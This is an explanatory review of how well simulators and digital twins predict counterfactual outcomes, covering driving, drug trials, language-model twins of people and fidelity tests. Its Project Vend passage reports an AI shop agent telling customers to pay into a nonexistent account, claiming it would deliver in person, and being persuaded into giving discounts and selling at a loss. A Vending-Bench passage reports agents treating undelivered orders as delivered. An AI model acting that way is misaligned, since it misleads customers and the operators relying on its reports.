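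Most reconstructed scenes copy a vehicle's lights from the recording, so a car that brakes only in the replay shows no brake lights. When Hu and colleagues made brake lights and indicators follow each simulated driver's intentions, the automated car drove differently in a quarter of the scenes.

*ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) first predicts how other vehicles will move if the automated car takes a given action, then generates a video that fits those movements. On two datasets, its predicted movements were 9.6% and 25.5% closer to the recorded ones than those of Cosmos3, a leading competitor. However, these comparisons are possible only for the action that the recorded car took. For other actions, human judges preferred ReactDrive's reactions to those of five other models in 96% of 623 comparisons. As with DreamTrue's robot videos, these preferences show only that the reactions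 look plausible.

ReactDrive also computes only one set of movements for each scene and action. In the paper's example, a lane change is safe if the neighbouring car slows down and causes a crash if it doesn't. A planner needs the probability of each outcome, but a thousand ReactDrive videos of that lane change would all be based on the same prediction.

*WorldLens* (2025) lets a driving agent steer through generated video and measures how much of the route the agent completes before it crashes or leaves the road. This is a good test of whether the generated world stays coherent long enough to drive in. But there is no real drive to compare with, so the test can't show whether the same agent would have crashed on a real road.

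### Predicting how a patient would have fared untreated

The company Unlearn makes what it calls digital twins of trial participants. Its models learn from data on past patients and use measurements made at the start of a trial to predict how each participant would do on a placebo. These are twins only in a loose sense, because they receive no further data from the participant once treatment begins.

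Unlearn's *Summary of the EMA September 2022 Qualification Opinion for PROCOVA™* (2022) presents the company's method for using these predictions in randomised trials. PROCOVA, short for prognostic covariate adjustment, has three steps:

1. Train a model on past patients and use it to give each participant a prognostic score, which is the outcome it predicts without the new drug.
2. Estimate how strongly the scores will correlate with real outcomes, and use this to decide how many participants the trial needs.
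3. After the trial, estimate the drug's effect with a regression that takes the scores into account.

Let Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ be the average outcomes in the drug and placebo groups, and m̄₁ and m̄₀ their average scores. The regression estimates the effect as

(Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − c(m̄₁ − m̄₀),

where c is how much the outcome typically changes when the score rises by one point.

For example, suppose patients on the drug lose 5 points on a memory test and patients on the placebo lose 8, a difference of 3 points. The drug group was healthier at the start, and the model predicted that it would lose 1 point less than the placebo group even without the drug. If c is 0.8, the regression attributes 0.8 points of the difference to the drug group's better starting health and the other 2.2 to the drug.

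The European Medicines Agency accepted the method in September 2022 for mid- and late-stage trials that measure outcomes on a continuous scale, such as a test score. Its *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) describes the method as a special case of analysis of covariance, a standard regression in trials.

### Why a bad twin does not bias the trial

Patients are assigned to the drug at random, and the scores use only information from before treatment. The two groups therefore have the same expected average score, whatever the model predicts. In any one trial m̄₁ and m̄₀ will differ a little, but over many trials the differences average to zero, so the correction doesn't bias the estimate.

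If the model predicts 10 points too much decline for everybody, the 10 points cancel when we subtract one group's average from the other's. If it is badly wrong only about older patients, both groups will on average have the same share of them. If its predictions are pure noise, c will be close to zero and the predictions will have little effect on the estimate. A small bias is possible in small trials, but the EMA considers it typically negligible. In large trials, the risk of declaring a useless drug effective stays at its usual level if the groups are the same size or their outcomes vary equally.

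This protection requires the trial's statisticians to fix the model beforehand, without using data from the trial, and to leave out anything measured after treatment starts. A true digital twin would break the second rule because it is updated with new measurements from the patient. If the drug improved a patient's memory by month three and the twin was updated with her month-three test, it would predict a better result at month 18. The regression would then attribute part of the drug's benefit to her prognosis.

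A bad model makes the trial's estimate less precise. If the scores correlate with the outcomes at r in both groups, the trial needs about 1 − r² times as many participants as it would without adjustment. The table starts from a trial that would need 1,000 participants without adjustment.

| Correlation between scores and outcomes | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 960 |
| 0.4 | 840 |
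| 0.8 | 360 |

Unlearn's Alzheimer's examples had correlations of around 0.4. A sponsor who plans for a correlation of 0.4 and gets 0.2 will enrol 840 people when the trial needs 960, and may miss a real effect. EMA therefore wants planners to allow for models that do worse on new patients. One way is to multiply the expected correlation by a factor such as 0.9, which Unlearn used for the Alzheimer's data, or 0.5 if nobody has tested the model on independent patients. With an expected correlation of 0.4, these factors give sample sizes of 870 and 960.

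Some of the reduction in trial size is possible without a twin, because many trials already adjust for simple measurements such as the patient's first test score. If that score alone had a correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, the trial would need 910 people, and using the twin would reduce that by another 70. EMA says that PROCOVA should do better than ordinary adjustment when it captures nonlinear relationships. It can also do worse, because its weights are fixed in advance, while an ordinary regression fits them to the patients in the trial.

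EMA did not endorse any procedure for building the model because it could not foresee which diseases prediction would work for. Few companies seem to use such scores so far. EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, recorded at a May 2026 meeting that regulators had seen only a few submissions with scores that combine several measurements.

### When the twin is the only comparison

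A sponsor might want to drop the placebo group and compare treated patients with their twins. The estimated effect is then Ȳ₁ − m̄₁, and nothing cancels the model's errors. Suppose treated patients lose 5 points and would have lost 8 without the drug. The model learned from older trials with worse standard care, so it predicts a loss of 10. The drug then appears to prevent a loss of 5 points instead of 3, and a drug with no effect would appear to prevent a loss of 2.

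Enrolling more patients would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With a placebo group, the same model would overestimate the decline by 2 points in both groups, so the errors would cancel. The EMA warns that old data may not predict untreated outcomes once the available therapies have changed. Unlearn notes in its application to the agency that methods that add patients from earlier studies to a trial cannot strictly control the false-positive rate.

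However, randomisation protects only the estimate of the average effect. Suppose untreated patients' outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that predicting the average for everybody gives a typical error of 10 points. A twin whose predictions have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes reduces that error only to 10 × √(1 − 0.4²), or about 9.2. If a treated patient does 5 points better than her twin, we therefore can't tell whether the drug helped her. We also can't use the main regression to estimate the effect in a subgroup, such as women over 75, because EMA says it doesn't give an unbiased estimate for subgroups.

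Waymo's crash study compared simulated drives by its software with real drives by humans. With no equivalent of a placebo group, any error in the simulator counted fully for or against the software. In a follow-up on the same crashes, Waymo also ran a model of a human driver in the responder simulations, except those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. If the reconstruction gives both drivers an extra half second to react, part of the error cancels in the comparison. Some error may remain, because the extra time may help one driver more than the other, and the result now also depends on the human model.

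Replaying a crash or a treatment with one decision changed is most reliable when the simulator has to add little to the recorded data. Software that stops at a red light does what drivers do every day, and it can avoid the crash without anyone else reacting unusually. In a trial with a placebo group, the untreated outcomes come from real patients. The closest equivalent on the road is to count crashes as automated cars drive, but Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles in the United States to show an effect on fatal crashes.

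## Can a market or an organisation be replayed?

People in a market or a company notice when somebody changes a price or a procedure, and they change their behaviour in response. They may also react to a forecast. If a regulator's simulator predicts that a bank will fail and the prediction leaks, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Physical systems don't react this way. For example, a table's friction doesn't depend on what a robot plans to push across it.

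Each history also happens only once. An economist can raise a price in fifty towns, hold it steady in fifty others, and estimate the average effect. But this works only if the towns don't affect one another, and a national competitor that sees the increase may respond in all hundred.

Language models can now forecast the average results of many economic experiments fairly well. They are much worse at predicting how one person will differ from another. There is very little evidence on whether simulators of whole markets or companies correctly predict the effects of a real change.

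### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) that a model fitted to past data can be a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, even if it fits the data well. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so the model's fitted parameters depend on the policy λ that was in force when the data were collected, and should be written θ(λ) rather than θ. If an analyst changes λ but keeps the old θ, the simulated people still behave as they did under the old policy.

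For example, suppose a bakery charges $3 a loaf, as does its only rival across the street. If the bakery charges p and the rival charges r, the bakery sells

180 − 60p + 40r

loaves a day. The owner doesn't know this formula. For a year she varies her price at random by a few cents, a day at a time, and the rival never notices. Because r stays at 3, her data fit the simpler formula 300 − 60p perfectly. She then asks the fitted model what would happen if she charged $4 from now on. A loaf costs her $1 to make.

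| Bakery's price | Rival's response | Rival's price | Loaves sold | Bakery's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | None | $3.00 | 120 | $240 |
| $4 | None, as the fitted model assumes | $3.00 | 60 | $180 |
| $4 | Chooses its own most profitable price | $3.33 | 73 | $220 |
| $4 | Matches the rise | $4.00 | 100 | $300 |

The fitted model predicts that the higher price would cost her $60 a day. If the rival matches it, she would gain $60 a day, and the model would have ranked the two prices in the wrong order. If the rival matches a share k of the rise, her daily profit is 180 + 120k dollars, so the rise increases her profit if k is more than a half. Her data contain no information about k, because the rival never had a reason to react.

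Her experiment tested brief changes that nobody across the street noticed, but she is now asking about a lasting change that the rival can read in her window. Confounding isn't the problem, because the experiment was randomised. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of 60 more precise but leave k unknown.

Lucas proposed instead to model what stays the same when the policy changes, such as people's tastes and costs, and to work out their behaviour from that. The third row of the table does this for a profit-maximising rival with the same costs and mirror-image demand. But the answer depends on what we assume about the rival. If it maximises profit while taking her price as given, the price rise loses $20 a day, and if it follows her lead, the rise gains $60.

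### Language-model twins of people

A language model might avoid this problem, because it can respond to a situation that is not in the shop's data. Researchers have therefore built "twins" of real people by giving a language model a person's earlier answers and asking it to respond as that person would. Like Unlearn's patient twins, most of these are twins only in a loose sense.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and the researchers gave the transcripts to a language model to create a digital twin of each person. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which describes a later dataset of the same kind, reports that the twins reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people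 themselves did two weeks later.

In a 2026 revision that uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report that people repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Digital twins based on both interviews and surveys matched 72.8%, which is 92% of the human figure. That percentage sounds better than it is, because many people give the same answers. Always guessing the most common answer matched 59.3%, or 75% of the human figure. The twins covered about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency.

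The extra information did not help the twins predict decisions about money. Participants also played five economic games with real payments, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Twins with full interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins that had only demographic facts and 0.21 for people who played again two weeks later. The twins also chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did. This failure is worrying because the games are closer to a market than a survey about religion or politics is.

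Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset, who had each answered more than 500 questions, to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. These included whether people would share a news article and what they thought of algorithms that screen job applicants. The twins answered the same questions, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with their twin's.

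Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than other people have twins that answer higher than other twins.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
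|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Five hundred answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. They improved the correlation more, but a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people.

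A model's ranking of people can improve while its average error stays the same. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both. Given more information about them, it might predict 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order.

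The twins' averages were off too, by 0.35 standard deviations for a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten people would be about as imprecise. Adding more twins would not reduce the error the way asking more people would, because the twins tend to be wrong in the same direction. The twins' answers also varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a well-known experiment but not at all in a new one. Peng and colleagues think the model's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known experiment. The new experiment is the closer parallel for a shop that wants to know what would happen at a price it has never charged.

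Most of these results come from GPT-4.1, now an old model. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but no version exceeded the 0.232 that GPT-4.1 reached with its randomness turned off. Park and colleagues got better results with Claude Opus 5.5, but they used different people and different questions, so we can't infer from their results how much newer models would improve on this.

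### Predicting an average effect and predicting a person

A simulator could get the average effect of a change right without being able to predict how any individual would respond. If we shuffled the twins' answers among the people within each condition of an experiment, each condition's average would stay the same, so the twins would still reproduce the average effect. But each person would now be matched with an answer from someone else's twin.

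In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured the two abilities separately in 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. For individuals, they subtracted each condition's average from the answers before correlating people's answers with their twins', which removes the part of the correlation that comes from the treatment. The table shows four of the experiments, with effects in standard deviations.

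| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Anchoring | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| Sunk cost | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Proportion dominance | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.26 |

The twins' accuracy on an average effect is not evidence that they can predict how individuals differ, or vice versa. The framing experiment tests whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The twins came close to its average effect but gave no information about who would answer higher or lower than others. In the proportion dominance experiment, they were the most informative about individuals but got the direction of the average effect wrong.

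Twins could let researchers recruit fewer people, as prognostic scores do in drug trials. The proportion of participants saved is at most the square of the correlation, so the correlation of 0.26 would save at most about 7%, and the median correlation of 0.028 would save less than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge twins by how much they reduce uncertainty about people, not by how closely the twins resemble them.

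Even a perfect correlation would not settle the counterfactual for one person, because the link between that person's two possible answers remains untestable.

Picking a simulator because its answers look realistic is also unsafe. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three language models to simulate an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The simulated answers' resemblance to the real ones was only weakly related to how accurately they reproduced the treatment effects. Choosing the model, prompt or target population that gave the most realistic answers sometimes made the estimated effects worse. Li found the same pattern in two more multinational experiments. The problem was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models inferred behaviour from attitudes. Similarly, matching recorded drives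 closely did not make the traffic models good at reacting to a changed drive.

### Forecasting experiments without simulated people

The best results for average effects come from asking a language model for the effect directly. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans economists had registered before running their experiments and asked how large each effect would be. To keep the models from seeing the results, she used papers whose findings first became public after each model's training data ended, and gave the models no web access.

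The test of the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, covered 862 effects from 21 papers. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, partly because most effects were small. We therefore need to compare its accuracy with that of simpler methods.

| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
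| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

Astra's error was about 47% lower than that of always predicting no effect. Some of the remaining error comes from the reported effects, which are themselves estimates from limited samples. Where Vivalt could subtract that part, Astra's error was 62% lower. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of the ranges did. The ranges were wider for effects that turned out to be harder to predict.

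This is good evidence that models can forecast the result of a new experiment, although the 862 effects come from only 21 papers and a few papers account for much of the error. It doesn't show that a model can forecast what would happen if a government applied the same treatment to everybody. Suppose an experiment offers training to 200 job seekers in a large city, and more of them find work. Some may have got jobs that other applicants would otherwise have taken. If the city trained everyone, that part of the gain would disappear. Even a perfect forecast of the experiment could therefore overstate the benefit of training everyone, for much the same reason that the baker's price experiment misled her.

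### Simulated crowds that can be saved and forked

Researchers put many simulated people in the same world to capture how people affect one another. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people at an outdoor university graduation ceremony so that emergency planners can try out evacuation plans. A language model decides where each person wants to go, and why, whenever that person gets new information. Conventional software moves everyone, slows them down in dense crowds and models how the fire or gas spreads.

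The program saves the simulation after every round, including each simulated person's position, destination, past messages and exposure to danger. A planner can go back to any round, move a police officer or rewrite an announcement, and run the simulation forward again. Five emergency planners from one university used it to make several changes, watch the outcome, ask simulated people why they had chosen an exit, and then branch from an earlier round to try another plan.

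Li, Shirado and colleagues don't report the replay fidelity of these forks. It may be imperfect, because some events, such as lightning strikes, are random and the language model may respond differently to the same request. Even with perfect replay fidelity, a difference between two branches could be attributed to the planner's change, but a real crowd might not behave like either branch.

For example, two of the planners relied heavily on coordinators who direct people to an exit. In the software, a simulated person reacts to a coordinator with a probability of 0.5, a figure chosen to represent moderate compliance. If only 20% of real people reacted, extra coordinators would probably help much less. Running more forks would not reveal this, because every fork uses the same 0.5.

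The planners caught one such error themselves. When a gunman attacked, the simulated people gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner interviewed them and learned that they were waiting for their group to agree on where to go, which she thought real people under fire would be unlikely to do. Another planner found that many of them gave nearly the same answers.

The planners' most useful discovery was that only one exit had a ramp, which they noticed when simulated people with accessibility needs crossed the entire stadium to reach it. Anyone can confirm this from a map of the stadium, whether or not the simulated crowd is realistic. Li, Shirado and colleagues present the system as a way to find questions to investigate. They state that it does not give calibrated forecasts, and they leave its validation to future work.

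### When a company changes how it works

Companies often have better records than crowds do. An event log records when each step in a process happened, such as receiving, checking or paying an insurance claim, and often which employee did it. Software can build a simulator from the log by inferring how often claims arrive, which step follows which and how long each step takes. An analyst then changes the simulator, for example by adding a clerk or removing a check, and compares the waiting times.

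Researchers usually test such simulators on the unchanged process. *Can I Trust My Simulation Model?* (Chapela-Campa et al., 2023) proposes measures of how closely a simulated log matches a real one in the order of steps, their timing and the build-up of work. *Learning Accurate Business Process Simulation Models from Event Logs via Automated Process Discovery and Deep Learning* (Camargo, Dumas and González-Rojas, 2022) reports that deep-learning models reproduce the timing of real processes better than conventional simulators, but analysts can't easily change one step in them to test a what-if question. The paper's method, which combines the two, matches the timing about as well as deep learning and keeps some of the ability to make changes.

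Neither kind of match shows how accurate the forecast will be after a reorganisation. The obvious test is to build the simulator from a log recorded before a real change, record its forecast, and compare that with the log afterwards. Such tests seem to be missing from the literature, or at least very rare, so we don't know how well these simulators do what companies buy them for.

A simulator can describe an existing process perfectly and still mispredict the effect of changing it. Suppose 9 claims arrive on an average day and a clerk can handle 10. If arrivals follow a Poisson process and handling times are exponentially distributed, the average claim takes 1/(10 − 9) = 1 day from arrival to payment. A shorter form would let the clerk handle 12 a day, so the simulator predicts an average of 1/(12 − 9), or a third of a day. But if the shorter form encourages customers to file small claims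 that they used to ignore, arrivals may rise to 11 a day, and the average claim would again take 1/(12 − 11) = 1 day. The simulator misses this because it assumes that arrivals stay at 9 a day.

### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run both a simulated shop and a real one. Its benchmark *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee, orders stock by email and sets prices. A formula calculates how many customers buy each product, based on its price, the day of the week, the weather and similar factors.

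Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with about $2,200 on average. But every model had some runs that went badly wrong. An agent might treat an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, then spend the rest of the run on irrelevant complaints instead of selling anything. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and some of the agent's failures resembled those in the simulation. It told customers to send payments to a nonexistent account and once claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. A reader of the *Vending-Bench* results could have expected that a long run might go off course in some such way.

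Much of the trouble, though, came from customer behaviour that the simulation lacked. Anthropic's staff persuaded the agent by message to give them discount codes and free items. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others then wanted one too, and the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also charged $3 for a drink that staff could take free from a nearby fridge. Customers in *Vending-Bench* could decline to buy at a high price, but they couldn't argue about it or tell colleagues that arguing worked.

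This is the same problem as the bakery's. The demand formula might be accurate for customers who face a fixed price, but the shop's customers learned that its prices were negotiable and acted on that. We can't measure how much of the difference in profit comes from this, because the two shops used different models, products and tools. An agent may also act differently if it recognises that a shop is simulated.

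Andon Labs later added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds in *Vending-Bench 2* (2025). In a second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic gave the real shop newer models, better tools and stricter procedures. The shop did better financially, but people could still persuade the models to consider bad deals. The real shop therefore helped to show what a simulation should include, but that does not test whether a simulation predicts the effect of a particular change to the shop.

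### How to label a fork of a field study

One episode from the real shop shows what such a test would involve. A customer offered the agent $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. We might want to know how the month would have gone if the agent had accepted the offer.

A researcher could enter the shop's stock, bank balance and messages into a simulator, let language models play the customers, and run the month forward from that state. Under the method in *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, she would label this run a fork of a reconstruction, not of the office itself.

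She would also publish three things along with the result:

- a list of which parts were real, recorded or simulated, including who or what played each person
- the real-world evidence behind each part, such as sales records for the prices or interviews for the customers
- every difference between the simulation and the original setting that could affect the comparison, such as how quickly customers reply or what the agent can see.

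The researcher then decides, before looking at the results, whether each difference leaves the comparison valid, weakens it or invalidates it for the question being asked. A simulated customer may be good enough, with a caveat, for testing whether the agent asks for approval before it spends money. But if we want to know what people would have bought, replacing them with language models invalidates the comparison, because we are trying to measure those people's preferences.

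When a conclusion depends on simulated people, the method also requires the researcher to repeat the experiment with at least one other kind of simulated customer, or to justify the choice of customer with evidence from real people. For example, one kind might haggle while the other doesn't. If accepting the $100 raises the month's profit with one kind and lowers it with the other, the researcher has to disclose that. Agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than it looks, since both could be wrong about real customers in the same way.

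The paper illustrates its rules with invented examples about travel and manufacturing, so nobody has yet shown that the rules lead to better conclusions. They would still help in the soft-drink case by separating what we can work out from the records from what depends on the simulation. We can calculate from the two prices that the sale itself would have earned about $85. But the answer to whether word of the sale would have led other customers to offer more, or to ask for favours in return, depends entirely on the simulated staff.

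## How can a simulator's fidelity be tested?

We can test a simulator against records of past decisions or against new trials of the real system. A hospital may have thousands of records, but its doctors chose each treatment for a reason, and that reason may also have affected the outcome. New trials avoid this problem if researchers choose the actions themselves, but a robot laboratory may have time to run only fifty of them.

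Past records can show that a simulator is wrong, but they can show that it is right only under further assumptions. A few real trials can correct the average result a simulator predicts for one policy. How much this reduces the number of real trials needed depends on how often the simulator is right about individual cases. For robot arms, the reduction has been about a quarter at best.

### What past records can show

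Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients with a condition received a drug, and 90% of those who received it survived. A digital twin predicts how many of the hospital's patients with the condition would survive if all of them received the drug.

Out of every 100 patients, 80 received the drug and 72 of them survived. The other 20 received something else, so nobody knows how they would have fared on the drug. If all 100 had received it, survival would have been between 72%, if all 20 had died, and 92%, if all 20 had lived. A twin that predicts 95% survival on the drug is therefore wrong, while one that predicts 80% could be right or wrong.

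The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. If a share p of patients received the drug and a share s of those survived, the survival rate if everyone had received the drug lies between ps and ps + (1 − p). The limits are 1 − p apart, which is the share of patients who received something else. If 80% received the drug, the limits are 20 points apart, and a million more records would improve the estimates of p and s without narrowing that gap.

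Cornish and colleagues prove that no test based on records alone can solve this problem. If some patients received a different sequence of actions from the one in question, the records do not determine what that sequence would have done for everybody. The hospital's records would be the same whether the 20 untreated patients would all have survived on the drug or all have died. A twin that predicts 92% survival is right in the first case and 20 points too high in the second.

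They therefore recommend falsification instead of certification. To certify a twin, we would need to show from the records that it is interventionally correct, and their proof rules this out. To falsify it, we find something that must be true if the twin is correct, such as a predicted survival rate of no more than 92%, and show that it is false. This works whatever reasons the doctors had for their choices, and requires only that the records are independent samples of the same process.

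Certification becomes possible if there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the doctors' choices depended only on recorded information and chance. A randomised trial guarantees this. If the hospital had chosen at random which 80% of patients received the drug, survival if everyone received it would be about 90%, and the records would also refute the twin that predicts 80% survival. The assumption also holds when the recorded state and the action fully determine the next state, as they nearly do in some simple machines. It is doubtful in ordinary hospital records, because a doctor may withhold a drug from a patient who looks frail without recording the frailty.

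A middle option, called sensitivity analysis, is to assume a limit on the confounding. Suppose that between 70% and 100% of the 20 untreated patients, or 14 to 20 of them, would have survived on the drug. Overall survival would then be between 86% and 92%, and the twin that predicts 80% would be wrong. This narrower range is reliable only if the assumption is correct.

### Why a close match can mislead

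A developer who skips the bounds and compares the twin directly with the patients who received the drug can reach the wrong conclusion about the twin, as the table shows for two groups of patients.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who received the drug | 95% | 30% |
| Survival among those who received it | 90% | 90% |
| Possible survival if everyone received it | 85.5% to 90.5% | 27% to 97% |
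| Twin's prediction | 92% | 60% |
| Result of the test | Wrong | Undecided |

The prediction for group A is impossible, even though it is only two points above the recorded rate. The prediction for group B is 30 points below the recorded rate but could still be correct, because the doctors may have given the drug only to the strongest patients.

Cornish and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on blood bicarbonate. The test rejected the twin for one group of patients where the twin's average was close to the recorded one, but not for another group where the two averages were further apart.

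### A test on sepsis patients

The twin in that example was the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body. Cornish and colleagues first released the study in 2023 and published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026. In the 2023 version, they compared Pulse with the records of 11,677 sepsis patients from a Boston hospital. They used the first four hours of intensive care, with one set of measurements and one treatment decision per hour. Each decision was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

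Bounds tend to widen when a treatment has several steps, because fewer patients follow the whole sequence. The calculation gives patients whose treatment departs from the sequence the lowest possible outcome for the lower bound and the highest for the upper bound. If 80% of the remaining patients follow the sequence at each hour, only 0.8⁴, or 41%, follow it for all four hours, and the bounds are 59% of the possible range apart.

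For a measurement such as blood glucose, the lowest and highest possible values are so extreme that bounds based on them would be useless. Cornish and colleagues therefore replaced every value below the 20th percentile with the 20th percentile, and every value above the 80th with the 80th. This narrows the bounds, but the test then can't detect some errors about very sick patients. If a patient's glucose is above the 80th percentile, a simulated value twice as high counts as a perfect match.

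They set aside 5% of the records to decide what to test, which gave 721 combinations of a measurement, an hour, a treatment sequence and a group of patients. For each combination they tested whether Pulse's average was too low and whether it was too high, a total of 1,442 hypotheses. The tests compared 26,115 simulated patients with the remaining records, using a correction that keeps the chance of even one false rejection at or below 5%. The table shows results for six of the 14 quantities.

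| Quantity | Rejections | Hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 24 | 94 |
| Sodium | 21 | 94 |
| Potassium | 13 | 94 |
| Skin temperature | 10 | 86 |
| Glucose | 5 | 96 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 2 | 154 |

The share of chloride hypotheses rejected understates how often Pulse failed. An average can't be both too low and too high, so at most 47 of the 94 hypotheses could be rejected, and Pulse failed in about half of the situations tested. It consistently underestimated chloride and skin temperature and overestimated sodium and glucose. A developer can use this pattern to find the faulty part of the model, and a doctor can stop relying on those outputs.

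### What a non-rejection means

The test rejected only 2 of 154 hypotheses about systolic blood pressure, but this doesn't show that Pulse simulates blood pressure well. Its predictions may be accurate, they may be wrong but inside the bounds, or there may be too few patients to tell. The procedure also never rejects the twin's prediction for a treatment sequence that no patient in the group received.

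A simulator can pass a comparison with real experiments because there are too few trials to detect its error. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) calls a simulated robot task "consistent with real" if the 95% interval for the difference between the simulated and real averages, each from 20 trials, includes zero. If trials were scored only as success or failure, a simulator that predicted a 65% success rate for a task with a real rate of 35% would pass about half the time. The study scores partial progress, which usually makes the averages less noisy, but a pass still means only that 20 trials did not reveal a difference.

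To support a simulator, researchers would have to show that the whole confidence interval for the difference between simulated and real success rates lies within some tolerance, such as ten percentage points either way. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), measuring one success rate that precisely takes about 100 real trials. Even then, the simulator would pass only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero.

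People can also inspect a simulator's output for mistakes. *Memphis* (2026) turned an AI model's real-world attempt at a task into a simulated task, then repeatedly audited the simulated runs and corrected the errors found. The paper acknowledges that such audits cannot show whether the simulator's facts and rates match the real evaluation. It also compared simulated and real rates for eight kinds of setback, and the 90% intervals overlapped for six. Overlap means only that the comparison did not find a difference. The other two rates are better evidence because they show where the simulation probably differs from reality.

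A test result can also go out of date. Cornish and colleagues assume that patients respond to treatment the same way when doctors use the twin as they did when the hospital collected the data. In *Validation of Digital Twins*, Hua, Lazarova-Molnar and Francis (2022) argue that developers should keep revalidating a twin because the real system may change soon after a test. For example, a twin that matched an aircraft engine in January may be wrong by June if a bearing has worn down.

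### Does accuracy on one action carry over to another?

Cornish and colleagues' bounds are widest for actions that people rarely took, which are often the ones we want to replay. To say more about these actions, we have to assume that a simulator's accuracy carries over from the actions people took to those they didn't. Laudy makes this assumption explicit and arranges the tests of a simulator in five levels. The table applies these levels to the robot that picks up mugs by the handle or the rim.

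| Level | What the test compares with reality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overall outcomes under each action | The share of handle grips that hold, and the share of rim grips |
| 1 | Outcomes within groups | The same shares for heavy mugs and for light ones |
| 2 | Individual outcomes | Which of the recorded grips held |
| 3 | The effect of changing the action | The difference between the grips in a randomised experiment |
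| 4 | Behaviour under stress tests | Whether two identical grippers get the same simulated result |

Level 4 also includes reruns that assume a different link between the two outcomes in the same case. These reruns show how much an answer about one mug depends on the assumed link.

A simulator can pass Levels 0 to 2 on past records and still get the effect of a change wrong. For example, a simulator that predicts a 50% success rate for gripping mugs by the rim matches the mug log perfectly, although a rim grip would have held 70% of all mugs. A randomised experiment at Level 3 would reveal the error.

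Laudy writes the assumption as an inequality. If the simulator's error on a tested action is at most ε, its error on the other action for the same kind of case is at most ε + δ, where δ is an "extrapolation penalty". Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03 for both actions. If δ is zero, the simulated difference between the actions is off by at most 0.06, so a simulated lead of 0.10 is enough to show which action is better. If δ is 0.05 for both actions, the difference could be off by as much as 0.16, so a lead of 0.10 is no longer enough.

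Laudy expects δ to be small for two doses of the same drug, especially when there are some data on both. It may be large if one treatment is a drug and the other is surgery, or if the simulator's training data contained nothing like the new treatment. He suggests three ways to look for a problem:

- Measure the simulator's error separately for each action. If the errors are very different, accuracy on one action is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.
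- Compare the simulated effect with the effect in a randomised trial. If the simulator matches the recorded outcomes of both actions but gets the effect wrong, its accuracy is not carrying over.
- Simulate two conditions that are known to have the same outcomes, such as two identical placebos. If the simulated outcomes differ, something other than the treatment is affecting them.

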